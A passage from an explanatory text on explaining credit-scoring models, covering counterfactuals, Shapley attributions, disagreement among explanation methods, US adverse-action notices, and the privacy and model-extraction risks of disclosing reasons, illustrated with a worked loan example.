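To decide which of these changes is the smallest, the developer has to compare euros with years and missed payments. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which measures how far a typical borrower is from the middle one. If this is 10,000 euros for income and four years for time at an address, the change in income has a size of 1.17 and the change in time at the address has a size of 1.47. This method doesn't work for missed payments if more than half of past borrowers have none, because the median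 absolute deviation is then zero and the program can't divide by it. The developer then has to choose what size to give a missed payment. Removing one is the smallest change if its size is set to 1, but the extra income is the smallest if it is set to 2.

The choice of distance measure made a large difference in an experiment that Wachter and colleagues ran on data about US law students. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from a student's race, earlier grade average and entrance test score, then looked for the smallest changes that would give each student an average prediction. When they measured distance in raw units, one student needed a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. When they used the median absolute deviation instead, the same student's grade average stayed at 2.7 and the test score rose from 18.3 to 34.9. For the two Black students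 among their examples, the smallest change also included changing their race to white. Students could not act on that result, but it would be strong evidence for a complaint.

The loan applicant has at least four counterfactuals to choose from:

| What would have changed the decision | New probability | What she could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 0.85 | Check the record, or ask when it expires |
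| An income of 41,730 euros | 0.80 | Aim for a 39% pay rise |
| 7.9 years at her address | 0.80 | Wait nearly six years |
| Two more years at her address and an income of 37,730 euros | 0.80 | Reapply in two years if her pay has risen by about a quarter |

All four are true. The missed payment is the most useful if the record might be wrong, and the combination in the last row is probably the best for planning. The address on its own doesn't help her much. Wachter and colleagues think several varied counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest one.

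A true counterfactual can still mislead her if another input changes too. Suppose she reads that 41,730 euros would be enough and takes a job paying 42,000 in another city. Her years at her address fall to zero, her probability is 0.77, and the lender refuses her again. Wachter and colleagues deliberately treat the inputs as independent, because an accurate model of how they affect one another is hard to build and harder to explain. This is a poor assumption for someone making plans, but they also point out that it is sensible for finding errors in the data. That seems right, since a clerical error in her payment record doesn't change her address.

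### Dividing the blame among the inputs

The most popular attribution method comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. In the loan case, the inputs are the team, and the method divides the difference between the refused applicant's output and that of a reference applicant, whom the developer has to choose. Suppose the reference applicant has an income of 40,000 euros, no missed payments and five years at the same address. The reference applicant's z is 2.5 and the refused applicant's is 0.8, so the method divides a difference of −1.7.

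The program starts with the reference applicant and replaces the three facts one at a time with the refused applicant's, noting how much the output changes at each step. The order can affect the result, so the program goes through all six possible orders and takes the average. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of inputs and the sum covers every group S of inputs that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the reference applicant's. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

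Since z is a plain sum, the order makes no difference, and each feature's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two people's values. The share for income is 0.05 × (30 − 40) = −0.5, for the missed payment −0.9, and for the address 0.1 × (2 − 5) = −0.3, so the missed payment is the main reason.

Comparing her instead with someone who earns 55,000 euros, has no missed payments and has also spent two years at the same address changes the shares to −1.25 for income, −0.9 for the missed payment and 0 for the address. Income is now the main reason, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* describes another common reference, a case in which every input is zero. Against that reference, her income gets +1.5 and counts strongly in her favour.

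The developer also has to choose which output to divide among the inputs. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the most important input, and the sign of an input's share, can depend on whether the developer explains the probability, its logarithmic form (z in the loan model) or the final decision. The table shows this for the applicant. In the "decision" rows, a loan counts as 1 and a refusal as 0.

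| Reference applicant | Output | Income | Missed payment | Address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 euros, none missed, 5 years | z | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| | Probability | −7 points | −12 points | −4 points |
| | Decision | −1/6 | −2/3 | −1/6 |
| 55,000 euros, none missed, 2 years | z | −1.25 | −0.9 | 0 |
| | Probability | −15 points | −11 points | 0 |
| | Decision | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

In the last row, income and the missed payment tie because matching the reference applicant on either one would have got her the loan.

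Real systems usually average over a group of past applicants instead of using one reference person. With 100 inputs there are 2^100 groups S, so the software examines only a sample. Replacing one input at a time can also create implausible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years at the same address. Some versions avoid this by keeping related inputs consistent, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that these versions can give a share to an input the model never uses. A lender could then blame the applicant's age, which isn't in the formula, because young people tend to have moved recently.

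Supporters of Shapley values often cite a proof that no other method satisfies a certain set of reasonable conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reply that different ways of applying the method to a model give very different results, so the proof doesn't single out one explanation. The table above supports this, since all six rows are correct calculations.

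A developer who uses attributions should therefore settle some questions before the system makes any decisions, and disclose the answers:

- Who are the reference applicants?
- Do the shares divide up z, the probability or the decision?
- How does the software treat inputs that usually change together?
- How many of the shares go into the letter?

For a refusal, the best reference is probably the group of people who only just got a loan. Suppose they average an income of 28,000 euros, 0.3 missed payments and 2.6 years at their address, which gives a z of 1.39. The refused applicant's shares are then +0.1 for income, −0.63 for the missed payment and −0.06 for the address. This comparison prevents the lender from blaming her income when it has lent to people who earned less. The letter can describe the group in a few words, such as "compared with customers who narrowly qualified".

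### When explanation methods disagree

Developers often run several explanation methods on the same decision and get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 said they often ran into such disagreements. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy contribute to a loan refusal in one explanation and count against the refusal in another.

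The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. The methods disagreed more on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, which had 20 inputs, than on data about criminal defendants, which had seven. They also disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave fewer than one in ten of the most important words the same rank. The researchers also asked users of these methods how they dealt with conflicting explanations. In 86% of the answers, users either followed an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

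Two of the six methods are easy to apply to the loan formula. The gradient measures how much the output changes when an input rises slightly. For z, the gradients are the weights, 0.05, −0.9 and 0.1, so the missed payment ranks first and income last. The other method, which is the rule Kim and Routledge suggested, multiplies each gradient by the applicant's own value for that input, and it ranks income first. Krishna and colleagues found that these two methods also consistently disagreed on the data about defendants. Both calculations are correct, but "most important input" has no definite meaning until the lender says what it is measuring.

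Worse, the results of some methods barely depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a neural network's output. In one test, they replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers. In another, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained the network again. An explanation of what the network has learned should change a great deal in both cases. The plain gradient and GradCAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same pictures from a network with random weights as from the trained one.

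The pictures had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, but an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced very similar ones. The result isn't conclusive, since *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that Guided Backpropagation passed a later version of the test, which combined several objects in one image. Still, a lender can easily adapt the idea by scrambling its model's weights and generating a batch of refusal letters. If the letters give the same reasons as before, they don't describe the model.

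An explanation can pass such a test without being useful. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that a perfectly faithful explanation can still contain nothing beyond the prediction. For example, the score from boosted trees moves in steps, so a tiny rise in income usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. A developer could truthfully tell the applicant that one more euro wouldn't have helped, but she still wouldn't know how much would. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mathematical result that attributions for a single case are informative only about sufficiently simple models, unless the developer adds information about how far the attributions hold.

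### When the explainer has an interest in the result

A developer looking for bugs wants the most revealing explanation available, but a lender that has just refused someone a loan may prefer one that the applicant won't dispute. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this difference makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for lawmakers' purposes.

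They argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, so whoever writes the explanation can choose among many plausible ones. On the German loan data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. In a made-up example with two groups of people, they shifted almost all the attributed importance from one input to another by changing only the reference data. Counterfactuals also varied by model. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of those that worked for boosted trees also worked for logistic regression, even though both models had made the same decision.

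The lender could exploit this without writing anything false. It could tell the applicant that 7.9 years at her address would have been enough and leave out the missed payment. She would have no reason to check her payment record, and an auditor who reran the model would find the letter accurate. Researchers have also shown that developers can build models for which explanation software reports harmless-looking reasons, but a lender hardly needs such a model if it can choose which true reason to give.

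Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the lender's explanations and query the model directly. An examiner has to be able to query the model anyway to check whether the explanations are true, and she can then also test for discrimination with cases she chooses. This is good advice for examiners, but the refused applicant can't query the model.

Even when a decision has no unique reason, some reasons are better than others, since anyone who can rerun the model can check whether a counterfactual is true. The bigger problem is that the lender can choose among true statements. A rule that it can't change from case to case would limit that choice. For instance, the rule could require every letter to start with any single negative record whose absence would have reversed the decision. The letter about the address would then break the rule, and an auditor could detect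 this automatically.

Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to abuse in this way, though they knew of no research that had tested this. The loan formula suggests they are only partly right. Its weights show exactly how the score was calculated, but the lender can still choose the reference applicant.

### Checking a reason before sending it

A lender can test most of what it says in a refusal letter by running the model again. The following procedure works even when the model is opaque or a language model has drafted the reasons.

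1. Reproduce the decision with the recorded inputs, model version and threshold. For the applicant, the result should be 0.69 and a refusal.
2. Make the stated change and nothing else, and run the whole process again. Without the missed payment, the result is 0.85 and a loan. With an income of 41,700 euros it is 0.7998, which is another refusal, so a letter that rounds 41,730 down to 41,700 is false. The lender should round up to 42,000.
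3. Go beyond the stated change. More income always raises the score in the loan formula, but boosted trees might accept someone at 42,000 euros and refuse her at 50,000.
4. Add changes that are likely to happen at the same time, such as moving house for a better job.
5. Repeat the explanation for nearly identical applicants, with incomes of 29,000 to 31,000 euros and one to three years at their address. In the loan model, removing the missed payment reverses the refusal for all of them. If the reason jumps around among such similar people, the lender shouldn't present it as firm.
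6. Give the letter to people like those who will receive it, and ask what record they would check and what they would do before reapplying. Some of the test letters should contain an error for them to find.

For an attribution, the lender does step 2 slightly differently, replacing each input in turn with the reference applicant's value. When the reference is the applicant with 40,000 euros and five years at the same address, replacing the income gives a probability of 0.79 and replacing the address gives 0.75, and the lender would still refuse the loan in both cases. Only replacing the missed payment reverses the decision, so the lender is justified in calling it the main reason. When the reference is the applicant with 55,000 euros, replacing either the income or the missed payment reverses the decision, so a letter that mentioned only income would leave out a reason the refused applicant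 ought to know.

A computer can carry out the first five steps for every letter. The last needs people, so the lender will have to test a sample and repeat the test whenever it rewrites the letter. It shouldn't rely instead on the technical scores that researchers use to compare explanations, such as how quickly the model's confidence falls as a program removes the highest-ranked inputs. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, found that such scores don't predict what people find clear.

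Researchers compared eight versions of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Each reviewer saw a case with the model's score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the Shapley values with short written reasons. None of the versions reliably made reviewers more accurate than they were without an explanation, but several made them more confident. Reviewers found it particularly confusing when the method compared a case with a reference case in which every input was zero.

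If the bank shows Ms Weber a chart of reasons next to each score, she may become surer that a refusal is right without getting any better at noticing when it's wrong. The bank should therefore count how many planted errors she catches with and without the chart. Applicants might respond differently because they know their own circumstances, but the British experiment on credit explanations also found that more detail could make people more confident even as they caught fewer errors.

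### Explanation types and explanation cards

Counterfactuals and attributions supply only one of the six types of explanation in the guidance that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The institute had earlier published a guide for public bodies, Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, but the joint guidance also covers companies. For the loan applicant, the types might look like this:

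| Type | What the lender could tell her |
|---|---|
| Rationale | The missed payment decided the case |
| Responsibility | Ms Weber can review and reverse the refusal |
| Data | The three facts on file, and who reported the missed payment |
| Fairness | How the lender checked that the model doesn't wrongly penalise groups such as people who move for work |
| Safety and performance | How often the score is wrong, and when the lender last tested it |
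| Impact | How the lender considered what a refusal does to people |

Under the guidance, an organisation should choose what to put first according to the setting, the seriousness of the decision, the data, the urgency and the audience. It doesn't have to put everything in one letter. A refusal letter should include the rationale, data and responsibility explanations, because the person refused needs them to challenge the decision. The other explanations could go on a web page, as long as that person can find it.

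Günther and colleagues propose making the rationale itself more reliable by attaching an "explanation card" to every post-hoc explanation. The card states in plain words what the recipient may and may not conclude from the explanation. In their example, a bank refuses a 32-year-old who has 4,000 dollars in her account and tells her she needs 14,000. She naturally assumes that 15,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and has saved the money. She may also assume that the bank gives similar people similar advice. With a complex model, all three assumptions can be false, and she cannot tell whether they are.

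To write the card, the bank has to search around the counterfactual to find how far each assumption holds. Günther and colleagues did this for a decision tree trained on German credit data. Their card tells an applicant to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks and warns that the advice stops being valid if she opens a checking account. It also lists facts that make no difference, such as her housing, and facts that may alter the decision if they change, such as her job.

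A card for the refused loan applicant could read:

> We refused your loan application because our records show one missed payment. Without that missed payment, we would have granted the loan. If nothing else changes, we would also grant it at any income of 42,000 euros or more. If you move house first, you would need 46,000 euros, and if you miss another payment, 60,000. We refuse anyone else with one missed payment, two years at their address and an income between 24,000 and 41,700 euros for the same reason. These figures apply until we change our model or our threshold.

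This is longer than Letter B but much safer to act on, and the lender can fill in the numbers automatically. The added detail reveals something about the model, so a lender that wants to keep its formula secret may resist including it. Günther and colleagues haven't yet tested whether cards reduce misunderstandings, and the sentence about other people might well confuse some readers.

Their card for attributions is harder to read and is meant for a doctor. It deals with a mistake that is easy to make with these methods. On a chart of many patients, the share for age may rise steadily with age, which suggests that a particular patient's predicted risk would be higher if he were older. In one of their examples it would have been lower, because changing his age also changed the shares of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise. The card shows the range of actual changes in the prediction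 when age changes, and if that range is very wide, the doctor knows to disregard the chart. This problem can't arise with an additive model, because each share depends only on its own input.

### Credit-refusal notices in the United States

US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before anyone used neural networks to make those decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough, so a lender that sent only Letter A would break the rule.

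The official commentary on Regulation B states that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. To choose the reasons, the lender may compare the applicant on each factor with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. It may also use another method that gives similar results. If the lender used the narrowly successful group described earlier, the notice would name the missed payment first and perhaps the length of residence second. If it used a richer group, low income could also be listed, or even come first, so two lenders with identical models could lawfully give the same person different reasons.

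The notice can also be very brief. The commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying whether the period was too short or why it matters. A refused applicant who sees "missed payment" and "length of residence" might reasonably think that staying put for another year would help, but it would raise her probability only from 0.69 to 0.71. The notice passes the test of truth and gives her a record to check, but it doesn't show what would have been enough.

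In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, took the position that a lender using a complex algorithm must give specific reasons, like any other lender, and may not use the algorithm if it can't provide them. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) added that lenders can't just tick the closest reason on the CFPB's sample form if it doesn't reflect what counted in the decision.

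The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists the 2022 circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. A lender should check the current status of the 2023 circular before citing it. The withdrawal removed the regulator's interpretation but left the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in place. Neither the Act nor Regulation B's requirement to give specific reasons makes an exception for complicated models, so a lender that uses a neural network must still tell a rejected applicant the specific reason, such as a missed payment. The lender has less reason to expect the CFPB to enforce this requirement, but an applicant can still sue.

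Regulation B has also changed. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, that two organisations sued the CFPB on 29 October 2026 for removing or narrowing three of the regulation's protections. The center represents them, so it isn't a neutral source. The CFPB's November 2025 proposal dealt with practices that unintentionally disadvantage some groups, with discouraging people from applying, and with special lending programmes. It didn't propose to end the duty to give reasons. But weaker rules on discrimination would make those reasons less useful, because an applicant who learned that her address had counted against her would have fewer grounds to object.

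## Protecting privacy and trade secrets while explaining

Telling an applicant the specific reason for a refusal may expose facts about earlier borrowers, help a competitor copy the model, or show future applicants how to manipulate their scores. Lenders sometimes cite these risks together to justify saying very little, but Letter B, which names the missed payment, raises some of them much more than others.

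### Who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a developer trained a model on a particular person's record. The answer alone can be sensitive. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns that she has HIV.

These attacks usually exploit overfitting, where a model fits its training examples much better than new cases. Training tends to push the boundary between acceptance and refusal away from the training examples, so a record unusually far from the boundary is more likely to be one of them. A counterfactual reveals this distance, which a refusal alone doesn't, because it shows how much would have to change to get a different decision.

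Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) made the first extensive study of the risk in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*. They trained neural networks on several datasets and calculated the gradients for each record. If a record's gradients varied little from one input to the next, they guessed that it was a training record. Half of the records were training records, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

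| Data | Inputs | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Did the attack beat guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 600 | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Diabetic patients | 127 | 64% | 61% | No |
| US census | 14 | 85% | 85% | No |

The attack worked on the two models in the table that were heavily overfitted. The loan formula has only an intercept and three weights, so if the lender fits it to thousands of borrowers, no single borrower has much effect on it. Letter B therefore reveals almost nothing about any of them.

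Attacks have improved since then. The attack in *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) requires only one explanation per person, plus about 30 records that the attacker already knows to be inside or outside the training data. On the shopping histories, it was right up to 95% of the time using counterfactuals. It also reached 85% using LIME, which imitates the model near one case with a simple linear formula. Shokri and colleagues had found that LIME gave their attack no advantage over guessing, so a developer shouldn't assume that a method is safe because an early attack on it failed. On the census data, the new attack was still right only about half the time.

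A model with few inputs can still be vulnerable, however. *Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on a neural network with 14 inputs from brainwave recordings. Counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. Averages can also hide the people at most risk. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies, describes an attack by Pawelczyk and colleagues on home-equity credit data. It identified about 5% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. If the two groups were the same size, about five in six of the people it flagged would be in the training data, even though it missed most of the people in that data.

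Interpretable models can also leak private information. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a study by Naretto and colleagues in which attacks succeeded more often on interpretable models, such as decision trees, than on opaque ones. A large tree can expose individuals because it can contain a branch that fits only one customer, such as a person with three missed payments and 31 years at the same address.

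Explanations that show people real cases carry the greatest privacy risk. Shokri and colleagues tested a method that explains a decision by listing the training records that most influenced it. When the method listed five records to explain a decision about a training record, the list included that record itself 21% of the time in the census data and 63% of the time in the data on diabetic patients. For children aged ten or under, who made up 0.2% of the patients, it did so every time. People unlike most others in the data were often easier to expose, but the figure for Black people in the census data was 16%, lower than the overall 21%.

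A lender could accidentally reveal a real customer's data when it explains a decision. Some software creates counterfactuals by taking an existing record with the opposite result and copying values from it into the applicant's file, so the applicant might receive another customer's exact income as a target. The developer can avoid this by building counterfactuals from round, invented values and testing them on the model.

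The letter can also reveal private details about the applicant who receives it. Suppose someone intercepts a chart with the Shapley shares from the earlier comparison, −0.5 for income, −0.9 for missed payments and −0.3 for the address. If he knows the weights and the reference applicant's details, he can divide −0.5 by the income weight of 0.05 per 1,000 euros and learn that she earns 30,000 euros, 10,000 less than the reference applicant. He can work out her missed payment and her two years at her address in the same way. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend treating explanations as sensitive data, with limits on who can open them and how long the organisation keeps them.

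### Differential privacy and the quality of reasons

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the result of a calculation. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A small ε means that adding or removing one borrower barely changes the probability of any result. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a person was in the training data. After seeing the model, he can be at most 52% sure if ε is 0.1, 73% sure if it is 1, and 95% sure if it is 3. To provide this guarantee, the training program limits how far any one borrower can shift the weights at each step and adds random noise to the shift. Practical versions allow a tiny probability that the guarantee fails.

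The noise makes the model less accurate. In Ezzeddine and colleagues' brainwave experiment, accuracy fell from 96% to 90% with ε at 10 and to 82% with ε at 1. The counterfactuals stayed about as close to the original cases as before, although nobody tested whether people found them useful. But with ε at 3, an attacker who had counterfactuals was right 79% of the time, slightly more often than against the unprotected model.

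This result seems to conflict with a theorem that Oksuz and colleagues cite, under which an explanation computed only from a differentially private model can't weaken the model's privacy guarantee. The discrepancy probably arose because the counterfactual software also used the original training data, which the guarantee didn't cover. An ε of 3 also permits quite successful attacks. A developer who uses differential privacy should check what data the explanation software uses, as well as how the model was trained.

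An explanation can stay accurate if the developer adds the noise during training rather than to the explanation itself. Suppose private training changes the loan model's weight for a missed payment from −0.9 to −0.8. The refused applicant would then need an income of about 39,730 euros. A letter giving that figure would be accurate because the lender uses the altered weight. If the lender instead kept the original weight and added noise to the letter, the stated income might be 39,000 euros. She could reach that income and be refused again with a probability of 0.78.

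*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) raises a related objection to the second approach, which is that noisy explanations differ each time the software generates them for the same person. It also warns that noise in training can obscure the relationship between inputs and outputs. The evidence on this is mixed, since *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that explanations remained as faithful as before, with a few exceptions.

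Developers can also limit what an attribution reveals by capping extreme values, hiding some of the shares or adding noise to them. Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, tested such measures on 15 explanation methods and reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their measured usefulness on average. They used only image data, so the figures may not hold for loans. A letter that gives only the decisive reason already hides most of the shares without stating anything false.

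### Recovering a model from its answers

Outsiders can reconstruct the loan model if the lender gives exact scores for four suitably different applicants. The model has four unknowns, the intercept and the three weights, and each score p gives one equation, z = ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Applicant | Income (thousand euros) | Missed payments | Years at address | Exact score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
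| A | 30 | 1 | 2 | 0.689974 | 0.8 |
| B | 40 | 1 | 2 | 0.785835 | 1.3 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0.845535 | 1.7 |
| D | 30 | 1 | 4 | 0.731059 | 1.0 |

A and B differ only in income, so the weight on income is (1.3 − 0.8) / 10 = 0.05. Comparing A with C gives −0.9 for a missed payment, and comparing A with D gives 0.1 per year at the address. Subtracting the contributions of all three inputs from A's z leaves an intercept of 0. The applicants have to differ in the right ways for this to work. For example, if all four had one missed payment, nobody could separate the weight on missed payments from the intercept.

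Rounding the scores to whole percentages hardly helps. With 69%, 79%, 85% and 73%, the same calculation gives weights of 0.052, −0.93 and 0.097 and an intercept of −0.03.

Counterfactuals also reveal a lot. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, one counterfactual plus one more for each input is enough to recover the decision boundary of a linear model exactly. The loan model has three inputs, so that makes four. The explanation card described earlier would give away nearly as much in a single letter. It told the applicant that she needed 42,000 euros, or 46,000 if she moved house first, or 60,000 if she missed another payment. Anyone who assumes that the lender uses a simple sum can deduce this rule:

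income needed = 28,000 + 18,000 × missed payments − 2,000 × years at address

This is almost exactly the lender's real rule. It doesn't reveal the probabilities, because doubling every weight and the pass mark would change them but not the decisions. So a competitor could copy the refusals but not the risk estimates, which the lender may use to set interest rates.

| What the lender discloses | What an outsider can recover from the loan model |
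|---|---|
| Exact scores | The intercept and all three weights, from four applicants |
| Scores in whole percentages | Close approximations of them |
| Exact counterfactuals | The decision rule, but not the probabilities |
| Only "yes" or "no" | The same rule, after about 30 well-chosen applications |
| "Because of your missed payment" | That missed payments count against applicants |

The 30 applications come from searching for the lowest income at which an application succeeds in three situations, with ten applications for each. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to find an income below 100,000 euros to the nearest 100.

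Larger models are much harder to recover. Each exact score from the neural network with 20,301 parameters gives only one equation, which is not linear. An attacker would normally settle for a copy that behaves similarly. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Miura and colleagues needed 2.5 million queries with gradients to train a copy of an image classifier to 81% accuracy, compared with 20 million using predictions alone. Smaller models are easier to copy. With 1,000 counterfactual queries, Aïvodji and colleagues built a copy that agreed with a model of census data about 93% of the time.

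Outsiders can extract part of even a very large model. In 2024, researchers recovered essentially the whole final layer of two small OpenAI language models for less than 20 dollars, using detailed probabilities that the service returned with its answers. OpenAI and Google then restricted what their services return. The final layer is only a small fraction of such a model, so the researchers were far from copying the whole model.

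A refused borrower gets only one letter, so the practical danger comes from online tools that let anyone try unlimited inputs. The lender can limit these tools to a few trials on the applicant's own file. Attackers can get around a limit by using many identities, but that is difficult if each one needs a verified customer. Adding a little noise is a poor substitute for a limit. In one set of experiments that Oksuz and colleagues review, it changed the copied model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

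A lender that uses a three-input formula and gives honest, detailed reasons for years probably can't keep its decision rule secret. It may not lose much, since a competitor with different customers would have to fit its own weights, and SCHUFA now publishes its point values. A lender with a large neural network has more to protect, but telling an applicant that a missed payment counted against her reveals very little about the network.

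### When applicants use the criteria

Companies also worry that applicants who know the criteria will game them by changing an indicator without changing the fact it is supposed to measure. The three inputs to the loan model differ a lot in how easily applicants can game them.

Time at an address is easy to game. Someone who moves out can easily stay registered at his parents' home, which doesn't make him any more able to repay. Income is easy to exaggerate if the lender accepts whatever people write on the form, but much harder if it checks payslips. To raise a verified income, most people have to earn more, which makes repayment easier. Paying bills on time is better still, because the behaviour that improves the score is close to the behaviour the lender wants.

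Gaming can be expensive for the lender. Suppose 100 people with a true repayment probability of 0.69 falsify their addresses and reach a score of 0.80. If the lender earns one unit on each repaid loan and loses four on each default, it expects to lose 55 units on these 100 loans. It would break even if the same people had really raised their chances of repaying to 0.80. Gaming also hurts honest applicants. Once many people falsify their addresses, address history predicts repayment less well, and retraining will probably shrink its weight. Someone who has really lived in one place for 20 years then loses most of her advantage.

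Secrecy does little to stop applicants from gaming a lender's model, since loan brokers can learn from their clients' results which addresses and incomes succeed. Only applicants without a broker are left guessing. A lender would do better to verify the inputs or drop the ones that people can easily change. If it can't do either, it has reason to doubt whether the input belongs in the model.

The case for secrecy is stronger for fraud checks. If the lender published the 500-euro limit of the network that flagged Anna and Ben, a dishonest applicant could overstate their income by 490 euros without being flagged. But Anna doesn't need to know the limit. The lender can tell her that she declared 3,000 euros, that it saw 2,000 in her account, and that a payslip would resolve the discrepancy. This gives her a chance to explain a late salary payment without helping fraudsters much.

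### How the law handles a claim of secrecy

Austrian law supported Dun & Bradstreet's claim of trade secrecy against CK because it generally denied people access to their data when access would compromise a business or trade secret.

The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion. A company's secrets and other people's data both deserve protection, but the company can't use them as a reason to tell the person nothing. It must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case, so a national legislature can't fix the outcome in advance. Chinese guidance that companies may protect their "core parameters" doesn't provide for comparable weighing.

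Calling information a trade secret also doesn't make it one. Under the EU's trade secrets directive, the information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and the company must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A points table that a lender publishes on its website would fail the first condition. The weights of an unpublished neural network would probably meet all three.

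The procedure suits disputes where someone must check a company's account against other people's files. In CK's case, an authority could check the other customers' scores on her behalf, since its staff have a duty of professional secrecy and it can demand all the information it needs. A court could also order partial disclosure.

However, Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that the ruling is likely to raise questions about when and how companies should consult the authority, and that it adds to the authorities' workload. If this delays decisions, they may come too late to help an applicant who needs a loan now. The Vienna court also asked what a person must receive when the authority sees more than she does. The CJEU left that to be decided case by case, so she may have to argue against evidence she hasn't seen.

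Lenders can avoid most of these disputes by giving the reason for a decision without revealing the trade secret. They can usually send Letter B straight away and use the procedure only when an applicant doubts that the letter is true.

### Different information for different people

Graded disclosure means giving the affected person, the auditor and the public different information. The loan case might look like this:

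| Recipient | What the lender provides | What the recipient still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The decisive reason, her data, what would have changed the result, and Ms Weber's contact details | Check that the lender really used the model it describes |
| Auditor or authority | The model, past thresholds, training and repayment data, and a way to run test cases | Learn facts missing from the files, such as why she missed the payment |
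| Public | The purpose, the inputs, error rates and the share of refusals that staff reverse | Find out why the lender refused a particular person, or verify the published figures |

The arrangement works only if the levels are connected. The applicant should be able to send her letter to the auditor, who can rerun the case and tell her whether the stated reason is true without showing her the weights. The auditor should also publish the number of letters checked and how many gave false reasons. Without these links, the applicant can't verify her explanation, and the auditor can examine the model without knowing what the lender tells people about it.

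Each level also needs its own protection. Oksuz and colleagues stress that limiting online queries doesn't protect a report that has been stolen, and that an organisation can't recall a model it has published. Statistics can also expose people. If the lender publishes refusals by town and reason, and one town has a single refusal, the neighbours might work out who it was. The lender should combine small groups before publishing, although this makes it harder for the public to notice unfair treatment of a small minority.

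### Whether privacy and explanation must conflict

Shokri and colleagues ask whether explaining models inevitably conflicts with protecting the people in their training data. There is a good argument that it does. A useful explanation has to reveal something about the model, and the model depends on its training data, so the explanation could always leak some information about that data. The researchers also suggest that an explanation that hides overfitting is worse, because it conceals how the model really reached its output.

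But this argument shows only that the leak can't be zero, and differential privacy can make it very small. Oksuz and colleagues find no general rule that richer or more faithful explanations leak more, because the risk depends on whether they contain the particular signal an attack needs. A table of gradients to six decimal places may help an attacker a great deal and be useless to the applicant, who would learn much more from "because of your missed payment", an explanation that may not help the attacker at all.

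Explanation can also help protect privacy. Müller argues that opacity undermines informed consent and anonymity, because people cannot agree to a use of their data, or promise to keep data anonymous, without knowing what the system might do with it.

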